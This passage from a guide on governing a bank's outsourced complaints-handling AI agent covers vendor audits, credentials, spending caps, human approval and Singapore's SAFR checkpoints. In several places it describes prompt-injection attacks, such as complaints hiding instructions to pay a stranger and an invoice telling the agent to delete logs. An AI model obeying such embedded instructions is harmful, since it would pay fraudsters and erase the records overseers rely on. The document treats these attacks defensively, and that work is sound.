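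Pinsent Masons' *Agentic AI changes supplier due diligence for financial services firms, say experts*, a law firm's summary of its own report, recommends asking whether a person takes part in each of the agent's decisions, only supervises, or has no role. Where people only supervise or have no role, the firm expects customers to require automated stops that disable the agent if its confidence drops below a threshold or if it attempts something outside strict limits. For the complaints agent, limits on actions are more dependable than a confidence threshold, because an agent that has misread a refund rule may still be confident. The firm also advises asking about defences against prompt injection, logs of access to the model, and a response plan for AI incidents that is separate from the general IT plan.

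Finally, the bank and the vendor have to agree who does what. The Basel Committee expects banks to monitor their own performance of these duties as well as the provider's. For the complaints agent, the division might look like this:

| Duty | Who performs it | Proof for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Block refunds over €500 that nobody has approved | Bank | A refused test refund of €501 |
| Issue, limit and cancel the credential | Bank | A failed call after a test cancellation |
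| Store the credential and keep it from the model | Vendor | Design documents, penetration test |
| Write the agent's instructions | Vendor writes, bank approves | Version history |
| Resist hidden instructions in complaints | Vendor and model developer | Results of attack tests |
| Keep the bank's data apart from other customers' | Vendor and cloud host | Audit report, test with two accounts |
| Maintain and patch the machines | Cloud host | Audit report |
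| Check the nth parties | Vendor | The nth parties' own reports |
| Answer to customers and supervisors | Bank | The board's recorded approval |

The contract needs more detail where two companies share a duty. If a complaint containing hidden instructions gets through, the vendor may blame the model, and the model's developer may blame the vendor's software.

### What certificates and test reports can prove

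For critical services, the Basel Committee warns that certificates "may not, by themselves, provide all the assurance banks need". It tells banks to use several forms of assurance and to assess each one critically.

A SOC 2 report is an independent accountant's opinion on a service company's controls. It always covers security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy or "processing integrity" (whether processing is complete and accurate). A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over several months, for example by checking that the company closed the accounts of a sample of departed employees.

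The bank should read the vendor's Type 2 report, because it lists the failures the auditor found. The bank should also look for the controls that the vendor expects its customers to operate, and check whether the report leaves out the vendor's own suppliers, as many reports do. The auditor does not normally reread complaints to decide who deserved a refund, so even a report on processing integrity is weak evidence that refunds were correct unless the vendor has a control for checking them.

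An ISO 27001 certificate shows that an outside body has examined a provider's system for managing information security, including how it identifies risks and assigns responsibility for them. The certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly checks. The certificate's scope matters most, because it may cover the provider's offices but not its agent service.

ISO 42001, published in 2023, applies a similar approach to the management of AI, and a buyer may expect too much from it because it covers AI. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the closest existing regime to certifying AI, but notes that it does not certify how any particular agent behaves.

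In a penetration test, the provider hires specialists to try to break in. They usually attack networks, logins and software, and may find that one customer can reach another's data. The test covers the agent's behaviour only if they also try to manipulate the agent, for instance with a complaint containing an instruction to pay somebody else. The bank should ask for the test's scope, its date and details of any unfixed faults. Under DORA, contracts for critical functions must also require the provider to take part in the bank's own threat-led penetration tests, in which testers imitate real attackers.

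A system card is a model developer's account of how it tested a model, usually published at release. It covers the model's behaviour, but only under conditions the developer chose. The complaints agent combines the model with the vendor's instructions, the bank's tools and a credential that can pay out money. Suppose a card reports that the model resisted 99% of prompt injection attempts, and fraudsters send the bank 20 complaints a day containing such attempts. At that rate, one would succeed every five days on average, and the developer's tests could not show how much money the bank would lose.

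European Commission rules forbid banks to rely solely on certificates or provider-supplied audit reports "over time". To use them at all, a bank must make sure that they cover the systems and controls it considers key, are up to date, and include a test of whether the controls work. A SOC 2 Type 1 report doesn't include such a test. The bank also needs a contractual right to ask for a wider scope, which it could use to have the vendor's checks on refunds added to the next SOC 2 report.

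### Agent Reliability Profiles

Hsu and colleagues propose a new kind of evidence, the Agent Reliability Profile, which would come from testing the agent itself. Hsu is a former acting head of the OCC. They circulated the draft for comment in September 2026, and it comes largely from MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks. A Profile is a claim about one agent as one firm has set it up. A vendor's assessment can support that claim, but no vendor could issue a single Profile for all its customers.

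The claim covers how independently and in what setting the agent works, which actions it may and may not take, and which controls contain it. Each part can turn out to be false. For example, a claim that people approve every important action fails if the logs show reviewers approving everything by reflex.

The complaints agent reads records, writes to customers, closes cases and moves funds, which the draft classes as irreversible. Its level of independence is harder to place on the draft's scale from T0 to T4. At T3, an agent handles the whole task but asks a person for help when it is unsure or meets a defined trigger. At T4, it works without approval inside fixed limits and must fall back to a tested safe state. An agent that refers large refunds to an employee fits T3 during office hours. If nobody is on duty at night, it is at T4 in practice, and the bank would have to show that the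 agent can stop safely without help.

The Profile keeps the same form at three levels of evidence:

- **Level 1, asserted.** Software compiles the Profile from the bank's documents and settings, and a named owner signs it. Nobody tests the agent, but the exercise can still expose a conflict, such as a policy that promises read-only access and a credential that can write.
- **Level 2, validated.** The bank tests the agent in its own environment.
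- **Level 3, verified.** A qualified independent assessor runs the same tests there.

The Profile's overall level is the lowest that any part of the claim has reached. If an assessor has verified the limits on refunds but the bank has only asserted the setting, the Profile is at Level 1. A separate mark shows that an assessor has also run the agent in a shared test environment, so that firms can compare results.

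Some tests set a minimum score that an agent must meet regardless of its average. An agent that settles 99.9% of complaints correctly could fail for attempting a single prohibited payment. A Profile also lapses after changes that could alter the tested behaviour, such as a new model. The Profiles in the draft's two worked examples last a month at most, and on that schedule the bank would renew its Profile at least twelve times a year.

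This is the right approach, since it assesses the agent that will handle the complaints. But firms have not yet tried it in the planned pilots, and nobody has settled who would qualify as an independent assessor. A Profile also does not cover fairness or compliance with consumer law, so an agent that wrongly rejected more claims from customers who write poorly might still stay within its permitted actions. The bank can use the structure for its own tests without waiting for a finished standard.

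| Evidence | Company's controls | Agent's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 1 | Design on one date | Not tested |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | Operation over several months | Tested only if a listed control covers it |
| ISO 27001 | Management of security | Not tested |
| ISO 42001 | Management of AI | Not tested |
| Penetration test | Technical defences | Tested only if the scope includes manipulation |
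| System card | Little or nothing | Model tested, not the finished agent |
| Level 1 Profile | Documents compared with settings | Not tested |
| Level 2 Profile | Tested around this agent | Tested by the bank |
| Level 3 Profile | Tested around this agent | Tested by an independent assessor |

### The audit rights that regulators expect

Regulators also want banks to be able to inspect providers themselves. Article 30 of the EU's DORA, which has applied since January 2025, sets out the strongest version of this right. For critical or important functions, the contract must give "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit" to the bank, anyone the bank appoints and its supervisor. All three may copy relevant documents on site if these are critical to the provider's operations. Other contract terms or company policies may not impede these rights, and the provider must cooperate fully.

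Article 30 qualifies the word "unrestricted" by requiring the contract to include a right "to agree on alternative assurance levels if other clients' rights are affected". This most naturally means that a vendor may offer a report in place of an inspection that would expose another customer's data, but cannot force the customer to accept the report. Microenterprises, which have fewer than ten employees, may agree to let the provider appoint an independent auditor, but hardly any banks are that small.

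EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, has published a question in which the questioner calls the wording "very troublesome" and suggests that it contradicts a law on communication services.

The Basel Committee's principles of December 2025 are less strict. Under paragraph 40, banks need only consider audit rights for themselves and their supervisors. Under paragraph 41, however, contracts for critical services should include these rights and extend them to key nth parties. That paragraph also gives prior notice of a new nth party as an example of a condition to include.

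The bank has no contract with the model developer or the cloud host, so it can get these rights only through the vendor, and only if the vendor has obtained them. Before signing, the bank should have the vendor state in writing what the model developer has promised it about audits. DORA requires the contract to state whether the vendor may subcontract important parts of the service and on what conditions. Sensible conditions would include notice before the vendor changes model developer, time to object, and a right to end the contract if the vendor goes ahead despite an objection.

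### What providers grant in practice

Providers write their standard business terms for customers in every industry, but some offer regulated firms a financial-services addendum with extra rights. EU data-protection law sets a minimum by requiring a company that processes personal data for the bank to allow audits and contribute to them. Those audits cover the handling of personal data, so the bank could not use them to investigate why the agent rejected valid claims.

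Some critical providers, such as large technology companies, use standardised global contracts, and negotiations over audit rights have "proven challenging", according to the *Response to MAS Consultation Paper on Proposed Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (20 April 2026) from ASIFMA, a trade association for banks and asset managers in Asia. ASIFMA was commenting on Singapore's proposals, but the obstacles it describes would also make it difficult to satisfy DORA.

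| Subject | DORA's requirement for critical functions | What ASIFMA reports |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | "Unrestricted" access and inspection | Some providers do not permit visits by individual clients |
| Supervisors | The same rights as the bank | Some providers want the supervisor to accept conditions |
| Cost of audits | No rule in Article 30 | Some providers may ask for higher fees |
| Location of data | Regions or countries, with notice of changes | Hard to negotiate where work moves between data centres |
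| Subcontractors | Contract states whether allowed, and the conditions | Strict prior notice may be impracticable for large global providers |

ASIFMA names no providers and wants lighter rules, so its account does not show how often AI companies refuse. But the Consumer Bankers Association and its co-authors heard much the same in the US, and reported in May 2026 that banks "frequently lack sufficient bargaining power" to obtain audit rights from large providers, particularly in cloud computing and AI infrastructure.

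Terms differ between providers and change often, so the bank should check the version in force on the day it signs, clause by clause, against Article 30. It should check whether an addendum covers the agent service by name or only older cloud products, and whether services still in beta are excluded. It should also look for clauses that undercut the audit right, such as one that treats the right as satisfied once the provider has supplied its latest SOC 2 report. That clause would leave the bank with no right to inspect anything, which falls short of what DORA requires for a critical function.

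A provider may also reserve the right to change its terms by posting new ones online. DORA requires the full contract to be in one written document in a durable format, and the Commission's regulation requires all parties to sign and date material changes. The bank should therefore attach the audit terms to the signed contract and exclude them from any right the provider has to change terms online.

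### Why audits are difficult

Providers have some good reasons to resist audits. Many customers may share the same machines, so an inspector with full access to one could see other firms' data. An aggressive test could also interrupt other customers' service. For a hosted agent, the vendor can avoid much of this problem by giving the bank a separate test account. The bank can then attack its own copy of the agent without affecting anyone else's, and the vendor can show the bank live settings and logs over a shared screen. Visiting the data centre would add little, since looking at the servers would not reveal whether the agent is misreading refund rules.

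Model developers also have trade secrets, including the numerical weights that make up a model and the methods used to train it. The bank can mostly do without these, and an auditor could not work out the agent's refund policy from the weights anyway. Pinsent Masons suggests focusing on how the supplier checks the AI's output, controls the use of data and maintains human oversight, rather than on the model's code. The bank does need to know exactly which model version it is using, how the vendor tested it and what faults are known. If the vendor calls those facts secret, the bank has to take too much on trust.

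Weak bargaining power is harder to fix. A large bank with 2,000 complaints a day may persuade a specialist vendor to change its contract, but a bank with 20 has little to offer. Even the large bank may have no influence over the developer of the model the vendor uses. The Consumer Bankers Association argues that banks cannot credibly threaten to leave the dominant AI and cloud companies because there is often no alternative. It wants US regulators not to criticise banks for lacking information that no customer can buy, and to accept reports about vendors that refuse reasonable requests. The reports are a good idea because regulators could see which companies repeatedly refuse. Excusing banks for missing information is riskier when an agent can pay out money. A bank that cannot get essential evidence can lower the agent's refund limit or require approval for every payment.

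### Sharing the work of auditing

In a pooled audit, several customers of the same provider agree on the questions, appoint one team of auditors and share the findings. The Commission's regulation expressly allows both pooled audits and pooled penetration tests. If 40 banks used the complaints vendor and each inspected it separately for a week every year, the vendor would have inspectors on site for 40 weeks a year. If they instead shared a single three-week audit costing €200,000, each bank would pay €5,000, which even the small bank could probably afford. The vendor would also find it harder to refuse 40 customers acting together.

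A pooled audit works best for what the customers have in common, such as how the vendor separates their data, stores credentials and controls its staff. It would miss an error in one bank's refund rules or an overly broad credential. Hsu and colleagues suggest a similar division for platforms on which firms build many agents. An assessor would verify once that the platform enforces its limits on every agent, and each agent's Profile would build on that result. But a fault in the shared result would undermine every Profile that depends on it.

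The Consumer Bankers Association proposes a standard set of due-diligence questions that regulators would recognise. Banks now send the same vendors largely the same questionnaires, so this would save time for both banks and vendors. Each bank would still have to ask about its own use of the agent.

Supervisors can also examine providers themselves. In the US, the Bank Service Company Act lets the federal banking agencies examine companies that provide services to banks. In the EU, DORA has authorities directly oversee the providers they have designated as critical. Supervisors have more leverage than any single bank, but the Association points to limited numbers of examiners and uncertainty about which companies the US law covers. It adds that a handful of cloud and model companies matter most, and that a credible prospect of examination might make vendors more cooperative, which seems plausible.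 Under DORA, though, the overseer mainly assesses how a provider manages technology risk, including security, incident handling and testing. This is unlikely to reveal whether one bank's agent applies refund rules correctly.

Independent testing could answer that question, provided the tester is qualified and has no stake in the result. A tester who depends on the vendor for repeat business may be reluctant to fail it. Hsu and colleagues leave the rules on qualifications and conflicts of interest for later, so for now the bank itself should choose the tester and receive the full results directly.

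The industry objects that much of this is unnecessary. ASIFMA wants Singapore's regulator to accept ISO certificates, SOC reports and independent assessments as meeting its expectations, and to confirm that on-site inspections are not required where equivalent assurance exists. The argument is strong for data centres, where another visit after dozens of others will probably reveal nothing new. But SOC reports and ISO certificates do not normally test what an agent does, so the argument is weak for agents. An EU bank could not rely on these documents alone in any case.

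The US trade groups object more strongly to auditing nth parties. They say banks cannot be expected to vet companies with which they have no contract, and may face legal hurdles in even asking to see a vendor's contracts with its suppliers. They want banks to check how well the vendor supervises its suppliers instead. That is reasonable for most of the chain, and it is enough for judging the model's behaviour, because the bank can test the model through the finished agent. The bank still needs evidence about confidentiality from the model developer, even if it arrives through the vendor, because testing the agent will not show who at the developer can read the complaints.

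### An audit programme for the complaints agent

The bank can do most of the work remotely, using a test account with the vendor and a copy of its own systems in which refunds move no real money.

| Step | What the bank does | Finding that stops the deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Request documents | Obtains the SOC 2 Type 2 report, ISO certificates with their scope, latest penetration test, model's system card, supply-chain map and list of staff with access | The vendor refuses audit rights to the bank or its supervisor, or will not name the model developer |
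| Replay old cases, remotely | Runs 3,000 closed complaints with known correct answers | A serious error that the vendor cannot explain and correct |
| Attack the agent, remotely | Sends hidden instructions, demands for large refunds and questions about other people's accounts | A forbidden payment goes through, or another person's data appears |
| Cause failures, remotely | Cancels the credential during a session, cuts off a tool, leaves a request for approval unanswered overnight | The cancelled credential still works, or the agent pays when it should wait |
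| Inspect the vendor, on site or in a pooled audit | Compares live settings with the documents, watches staff open a test transcript and looks for the log entry | Staff can read transcripts without leaving a record |
| Check nth parties, through the vendor | Obtains reports from the model developer and cloud host, and written confirmation of audit rights | Nobody can show who at the developer can read complaints |

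A serious error means refunding the wrong person or refusing a refund that the law requires. If the agent makes no such errors in 3,000 cases, the bank can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%, or two cases a day. With no errors in only 300 cases, the bank could be equally confident only that the rate is below about 1%, or 20 cases a day. Both figures assume that future complaints resemble the old ones and that nobody changes the agent.

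Language models can also give different answers to the same question. The bank should therefore run perhaps 100 difficult complaints through the agent ten times each, and count a complaint as passed only if the agent gives the correct refund every time.

Some findings need only a deadline. If an ISO certificate has just expired or a penetration test is a few months late, the bank can set a date for fixing the problem and keep the refund limit low until then. But if the agent tries to pay €900 without approval, the bank should hold the launch until the vendor has found the cause and the agent has passed the tests again, even if the bank's own system blocks the payment. The agent did not follow its instructions, and the same fault could produce wrong refunds of €400 that no limit would catch.

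## Giving the agent access: credentials, limits and approvals

An agent that has passed the bank's tests cannot issue refunds until the bank gives it a credential. The type of credential determines whether the bank can tell the agent's actions from an employee's. It also affects how much damage a fault or a thief can do. Theft is a particular concern with a hosted agent because another company often stores the credential.

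### Shared logins, service accounts and delegated tokens

The quickest way to give an agent access is to share an employee's username and password, but the bank then can't track or control the agent separately. If the complaints agent uses Maria's login, the bank's logs show Maria issuing refunds all night, and nobody can tell her refunds from the agent's. If one of them is wrong, she can blame the agent, and a dishonest employee could hide thefts among its payments. The agent can also open everything Maria can, and the bank can't lock it out without locking her out too. Chia Der Jiun, the head of the Singaporean regulator MAS, similarly warned consumers in November not to share logins with agents, because there are too few safeguards to keep agents within their instructions (Goh, 2026, *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details*).

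A service account is an account for a piece of software. If the agent uses one, the logs distinguish its actions from those of staff, and the bank can disable the agent without disabling any staff accounts. But the logs do not show on whose behalf the agent acted, and if several agents share the account, the logs do not show which of them issued a refund. In the deployment that Guda and colleagues describe, when one agent asked another for information that influenced a credit decision, the audit trail did not make clear which of them had made the decision.

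The best option is a delegated token that names both the agent and the person it acts for. OAuth, the standard that lets an app read somebody's calendar without knowing their password, has an extension for this called token exchange. The Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, published it in 2020 as RFC 8693.

The exchange starts with two tokens, one for the person and one for the agent. The bank's complaints system sends both to the bank's login server, along with the permissions it wants. The server checks whether this agent may act for this person and returns a new token with a short life. RFC 8693 allows the new token to name only the person, which it calls impersonation, but that would recreate the problem with Maria's login. For delegation, the token also contains an "act" claim, short for actor, which names the agent. The main contents might look like this, with notes after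 the slashes:

```
{
  "iss": "bank-login-server",      // who issued the token
  "aud": "complaints-systems",     // where it is valid
  "sub": "duty-manager-17",        // the person responsible
  "act": {
    "sub": "complaints-agent-01"   // the agent using it
  },
  "scope": "complaint:read payment:read refund:write",
  "exp": 1796439600                // expires 03:00 UTC, 5 Dec 2026
}
```

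The login server signs the token, so changing a name or extending the expiry time invalidates the token. When the agent issues a refund, the refund system can record that complaints-agent-01 made the payment under duty manager 17's authority. If the agent passes work to a second agent, the next token can list the second agent as the current actor and keep the first agent's name inside the claim. RFC 8693 treats the earlier names as information only, so the refund system should use the person and the current actor to decide whether to allow a payment.

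The manager's name in the token shows who was responsible for the agent at that hour. It does not prove that the manager looked at the case, because the agent settles about 670 complaints in an eight-hour night shift and the same name would appear on all of them. If an employee approves a particular refund, the bank should record that person separately. It should also give the agent a new identity whenever it accepts a new model version. Otherwise, two different systems' decisions will appear in the logs under one name.

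### The Salesloft Drift breach

The placeholder design that Anthropic and OpenAI use keeps the credential in the provider's vault, away from a manipulated agent, but does not protect it if somebody breaks into the provider.

In August 2025, an attacker used stolen OAuth tokens to read data from hundreds of companies' Salesforce accounts, where the companies stored records about their clients. They had connected those accounts to Drift, an AI chat agent that talks to visitors on their websites. Drift's owner, the sales software company Salesloft, held the tokens for these connections. The attacker took them from Drift's cloud environment, according to a company statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*.

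In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google's investigators Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) date the thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August. The attacker exported large amounts of data, including support cases and user records, from many companies' Salesforce accounts and searched it for passwords and keys to other systems. The investigators found no flaw in Salesforce's core platform. Salesforce's systems accepted the tokens because they were genuine.

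On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce. Salesloft's alert that day urged customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but did not mention the stolen tokens, as Krebs on Security (2025) pointed out. According to early statements, only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce were affected. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues reported that the attacker had used other Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They now advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

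Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, reported that the attacker first entered its Salesforce account on 12 August. On 17 August, the attacker copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare learned of the breach only when Salesforce and Salesloft told it on 23 August, eleven days after the first login and three days after Salesloft had revoked the tokens.

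Some of Cloudflare's customers had pasted passwords, logs or keys into their support requests. Cloudflare searched the stolen text, found 104 of its own access tokens and replaced them all, though it saw no sign of misuse. It told the affected customers on 2 September. Most of them had probably never dealt with Salesloft, the Cloudflare supplier through which their information had leaked. Cloudflare accepted that it was "responsible for the choice of tools we use". Outsourcing rules treat banks the same way.

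Cloudflare disabled the Drift connection, removed Salesloft's software and disconnected every other outside service from its Salesforce account. It then reconnected those other services one by one with new credentials, which it now replaces every week. Cloudflare recommends giving vendors only the access they need, never letting them use administrator accounts, accepting their connections only from expected network addresses, and watching for large exports. Salesloft took Drift offline and changed the stolen credentials, according to The Record.

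The total damage is uncertain. Google told The Hacker News (2025) in August that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. In September, The Hacker News (2025) reported that 22 organisations had confirmed an impact. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained why the tokens were in that cloud environment.

SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) argues that most customers probably saw Drift as just another approved app, even though the safety of their Salesforce data depended on the security of Salesloft's cloud. The complaints vendor's vault would create the same dependence, and the token it holds could also be used to pay out money.

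The attacker also took refresh tokens, which a service uses to obtain new access tokens when the old ones expire. A one-hour expiry gives little protection if the attacker can renew the token. The bank should therefore keep the ability to renew tokens to itself and send the vendor only access tokens that expire.

### Where to keep the credential

The main alternative to the vendor's vault is a gateway, a server at the bank that receives each request from the agent, checks it and adds the credential for the refund system, so the vendor never holds that credential. The vendor still needs a way to prove to the gateway that a request comes from its service, and an attacker inside the vendor could misuse that proof. But the proof would work only at the gateway, which can refuse unusual requests and which the bank can shut down. However, the bank has to keep the gateway running around the clock,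 because the agent stops whenever the gateway does.

Another option is attested hardware. Some processors can isolate a running program and its data even from the company that operates the machine. They can also produce a signed statement, called an attestation, that identifies the running code. The bank's server would check this statement before releasing a credential, and would withhold the credential if the code had changed since the bank approved it.

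Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) survey this technology in *When Agents Handle Secrets*. In their sketch of a single-agent system, the agent's core, its memory, its credentials and the checks on its tool calls all run inside the protected area, while outside tools and storage are not fully covered. They conclude that several of the hardware components seem mature enough for targeted use, but that no established framework yet combines them to protect a whole agent. Attestation also does not show that the agent's decisions are right. If a complaint contains hidden instructions and the approved code follows them, the agent pays the wrong person even though the credential is still inside the protected area.

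| Where the credential is kept | What a breach of the provider exposes | What the bank can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's vault | The credential itself, usable from elsewhere unless the bank restricts where it works | Revoke it, restrict network addresses, cap refunds |
| Bank's gateway | The ability to send requests through the gateway, but not the key | Refuse requests, close the gateway |
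| Attested hardware at the provider | Little if the attacker only controls the machine, but the agent's powers if the attacker can manipulate the approved code | Refuse to release credentials to changed code, cap refunds |

In all three cases, the attacker may also get complaints and transcripts that the provider has stored. For a critical service that can move money, the bank should use a gateway. A small bank that cannot run one around the clock might reasonably use the vault, provided it issues short-lived tokens and sets low limits.

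### Least privilege and separation of duties

Least privilege means giving an account only the access its task requires. The complaints agent needs to read one complaint, read the payment record it concerns and refund that payment. It does not need to search all customers, change an address or export a list. The bank can also automatically issue a separate token for each case, even at 2,000 cases a day. For example, one token might be valid only for complaint 48213 and the payments it disputes, so anyone who stole it would get access to only one customer's complaint.

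Limits on reading records matter as much as limits on making payments. The agent normally reads about 167 records an hour, two for each case. If the bank's systems cap reads at 400 an hour, a thief with a general token would need over 100 days to copy a million records. The attacker in the Cloudflare incident took only minutes to copy data because the stolen credential allowed a bulk export.

The bank should enforce these limits in software that applies fixed rules, not just in the agent's instructions. EFR's *Security Risks in Agentic AI for Finance* (2026), a paper by security specialists from European banks and insurers, considers a customer-service agent that somebody manipulates into sending a large "refund" to an outside account. It proposes a rule engine that blocks any refund that changes the receiving account or exceeds a set amount, and accepts refund requests only from an agent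 explicitly permitted to make them. The paper warns against relying on the model's reasoning for such checks.

EFR also recommends giving each transaction a unique key, so that a repeated request does not trigger a second payment. If the connection fails just after the complaints agent issues a refund, the agent may not receive confirmation of the payment and may try again. The refund system then recognises the key and returns the original result.

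Separation of duties means that no one person or system controls every step of a sensitive process. A bank would not normally let one employee change a customer's account number and then approve a payment to it, and it should not let the agent do so either. The vendor writes the agent's instructions, so it should not control the refund limit. The manager whose targets depend on closing complaints quickly should not be able to raise that limit alone. The agent should not be able to edit or delete the bank's logs, since one of the attacks EFR describes is an invoice with hidden instructions to do so.

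A bank could have a second agent approve the first one's refunds. This can catch careless mistakes, but two agents built on the same model may misread a rule in the same way or follow the same hidden instruction. A fixed rule or a person provides a more independent check.

### Spending limits

*Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon* (Tan, 2026) reports that Menon, a former head of MAS, has asked why anyone would give an AI agent looser boundaries than an experienced portfolio manager. The comparison is useful, but copying an employee's limits is not enough. An employee who settles 28 complaints a day and may refund €500 on each can pay out at most €14,000. The agent can pay out €1 million with the same limit per case, so it also needs a limit on the total.

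Suppose a fraudster or a fault causes the agent to issue 200 refunds an hour, more than twice its usual pace, each for the full €500. The bank loses €100,000 an hour. It notices after 30 minutes and stops issuing tokens. But many systems check only a token's signature and expiry time, so a token issued just before the bank noticed would work for another 60 minutes. The refunds continue for 90 minutes in total, and the loss can reach €150,000.

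Now suppose the refund system allows no more than €25,000 in any 60 minutes. The first €25,000 goes out in 15 minutes, and the system then refuses further payments. An hour after the start, the earliest refunds begin to drop out of the window, so the allowance renews and another €25,000 goes out. The tokens expire before it can renew again, so the total loss is €50,000.

The allowance needs to apply to a rolling one-hour window. If it reset on the hour instead, refunds that began at 10:45 could use up three allowances by 12:15, for a loss of €75,000.

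| Time to notice | Token lifetime | Loss without a cap | Loss with a rolling cap of €25,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 60 minutes | €150,000 | €50,000 |
| 30 minutes | 10 minutes | About €67,000 | €25,000 |
| 14 hours | 60 minutes | €1.5 million | €375,000 |

Thirty minutes is optimistic unless the bank has an automatic alarm, since Cloudflare took eleven days to learn of its intruder. Reaching the cap should trigger the alarm, which with these figures would happen within 15 minutes. The last row of the table shows what could happen if the alarm failed at six in the evening and nobody looked until eight the next morning. A second cap, on the total for any 24 hours, would help in that case.

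The caps must leave room for ordinary work. If the agent pays out an average of €60 per case, including cases with no refund, it spends about €5,000 an hour and €120,000 a day. An hourly cap of €25,000 is five times the average, which should cover busy periods. A daily cap of €200,000 would reduce the overnight loss from €375,000 to €200,000. When the agent reaches a cap, the remaining refunds should wait for an employee. Even refunds for unauthorised payments are normally not due until the end of the next business day, so a short wait should rarely break the law.

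These calculations cover only money paid out through the refund system. A cap does not help customers whose valid claims the agent rejects, and it does not stop anyone from reading customer data.

### Approval by a person

The bank can also require an employee to approve certain refunds before it pays them. Obvious candidates are refunds above €500, refunds to customers who have made several recent claims, and refunds for complaints that contain text resembling instructions. IMDA, Singapore's digital regulator, says the risk from an agent's actions depends on their scope, whether anyone can reverse them and how independently the agent works. By that standard, a refund to an account that the customer could empty within minutes deserves more caution than a letter asking for more information.

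If a tenth of the 2,000 daily cases need approval and each approval takes three minutes, the bank's staff will spend ten hours a day on approvals, which amounts to two full-time jobs over a seven-day week. Approving half the cases would take 50 hours a day, and approving all of them would take 100. That is still only a fifth of the 500 hours needed to settle the complaints by hand, so a bank could start by approving every case a new agent handles and relax the rule as evidence builds up.

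The bank could leave overnight requests until morning and save the cost of a night shift. About 117 would build up between six in the evening and eight in the morning, enough for nearly six hours of work. Waiting is safe only if the agent treats an unanswered request as refused.

A bigger problem is that reviewers can give each request less attention as volume grows. Suppose the number of requests triples to 600 a day but the bank still provides only ten hours of review a day. Each request then gets one minute instead of three. The reviewer may have time to read the agent's summary but not the complaint, and the summary is the part most likely to repeat the agent's mistake.

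Reviewers also learn from experience that the agent is usually right. If one request in a hundred is wrong, someone who approves 200 requests without reading them will be right 198 times. A careful reviewer would approve nearly as many, so the approval rate is a poor measure of whether the check works.

The bank can measure this by adding requests it knows are wrong and blocking the payments. If it adds five a day, it will have 150 results after a month. Suppose the reviewers approve 30 of them, or 20%. If real errors are about as hard to spot, roughly 12 of the month's 60 real errors also got through. The test takes the reviewers only 15 minutes a day.

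In comments to the Financial Stability Board, IMDA suggested keeping approval requests short, with the main risk factors and a confidence score, so that people can decide quickly without being overwhelmed. Short requests are sensible, but a confidence score could make the problem worse by encouraging reviewers to approve anything marked 98% without checking it. It would be better to show reviewers the two payments and the customer's own words, and reveal the agent's recommendation only after they have decided. If the queue is still too long, the bank should use fixed rules to reject plainly forbidden requests and approve plainly safe ones, leaving people only the cases that need judgement.

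### Singapore's SAFR framework

In July 2026, MAS and a group of financial and technology companies published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a design that combines many of these checks. It puts a checkpoint between each decision an agent makes and the action that follows. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes SAFR's four components.

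For the complaints agent, the process would begin with a structured record, which SAFR calls a governance envelope. It contains the action the agent intends to take (a €120 refund), the reason and the supporting evidence. The identity component confirms that the request comes from a registered agent. The controls repository supplies the rules that apply, drawn from the law, the bank's policies and any instructions from the customer. The disposition engine compares the request with those rules and selects one of four outcomes: deny, escalate, auto-execute or observe. The audit log records the decision in a form that reveals tampering.

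A refund of €120 to the card that was charged twice would go through automatically. A refund of €900 would go to an employee for approval, and a refund to a stranger's account would be denied. "Observe" presumably means the bank records the action for later review without stopping it.

The checkpoint should run at the bank, for instance in the gateway. If the vendor ran it, someone who broke into the vendor's systems might be able to switch it off and then use the agent. The agent also supplies the reasons and evidence in the envelope, and an agent that a fraudster has fooled will give a plausible reason for paying the fraudster. The rules should therefore rely on facts that the bank can look up itself, such as whether its payment records contain two debits of €120.

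SAFR is not binding. Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and does not indicate what future guidance might require. MAS reports that companies have applied it to payments and treasury work, wealth management and client engagement (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance*, 2026). These uses show that the design can work with different tasks, but not how many bad payments it has stopped. Better evidence may come from the industry pilots and sandbox tests that A-Team Insight expects next (*MAS Moves Agentic AI Governance From Model Oversight to Runtime Control*).

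### Proving which agent is asking

SAFR's identity check is straightforward for an agent that the bank has registered itself, but harder for agents that belong to customers. In November, MAS announced a common "know your agent" protocol as part of SAFR's next phase. Goh reports that it will give a financial firm information about an agent's identity, authority, mandate, origin and reliability, and about whom it represents. The firm would then decide what the agent may do and give it a dedicated secure channel. *MAS to develop Know Your Agent protocol for finance* (Tan, 2026) describes MAS's role as facilitating the protocol's development, so banks cannot use it yet.

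The example bank does not need to wait for the protocol, because it already has most of the information the protocol would supply. It chose the complaints agent, signed a contract with its vendor and entered it in the register. It can also check the agent's identity with existing technology. Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) recommends extending a company's current access systems to cover agents rather than replacing them. Some researchers consider those systems fundamentally inadequate for large groups of agents that create and instruct one another. They may be right, but the bank has a single agent with three tools, which is a much easier case.

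*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) lists the main standards and products. Besides OAuth, the list includes SPIFFE, a standard that gives each running program an identity it can prove cryptographically, and WIMSE, related work on identifying programs that operate across several systems. Microsoft sells Entra Agent ID, which lets a company manage agents' identities much as it manages employees' accounts. A bank that already uses Microsoft's directory could register the complaints agent there, name an owner and include the agent in its regular access reviews.

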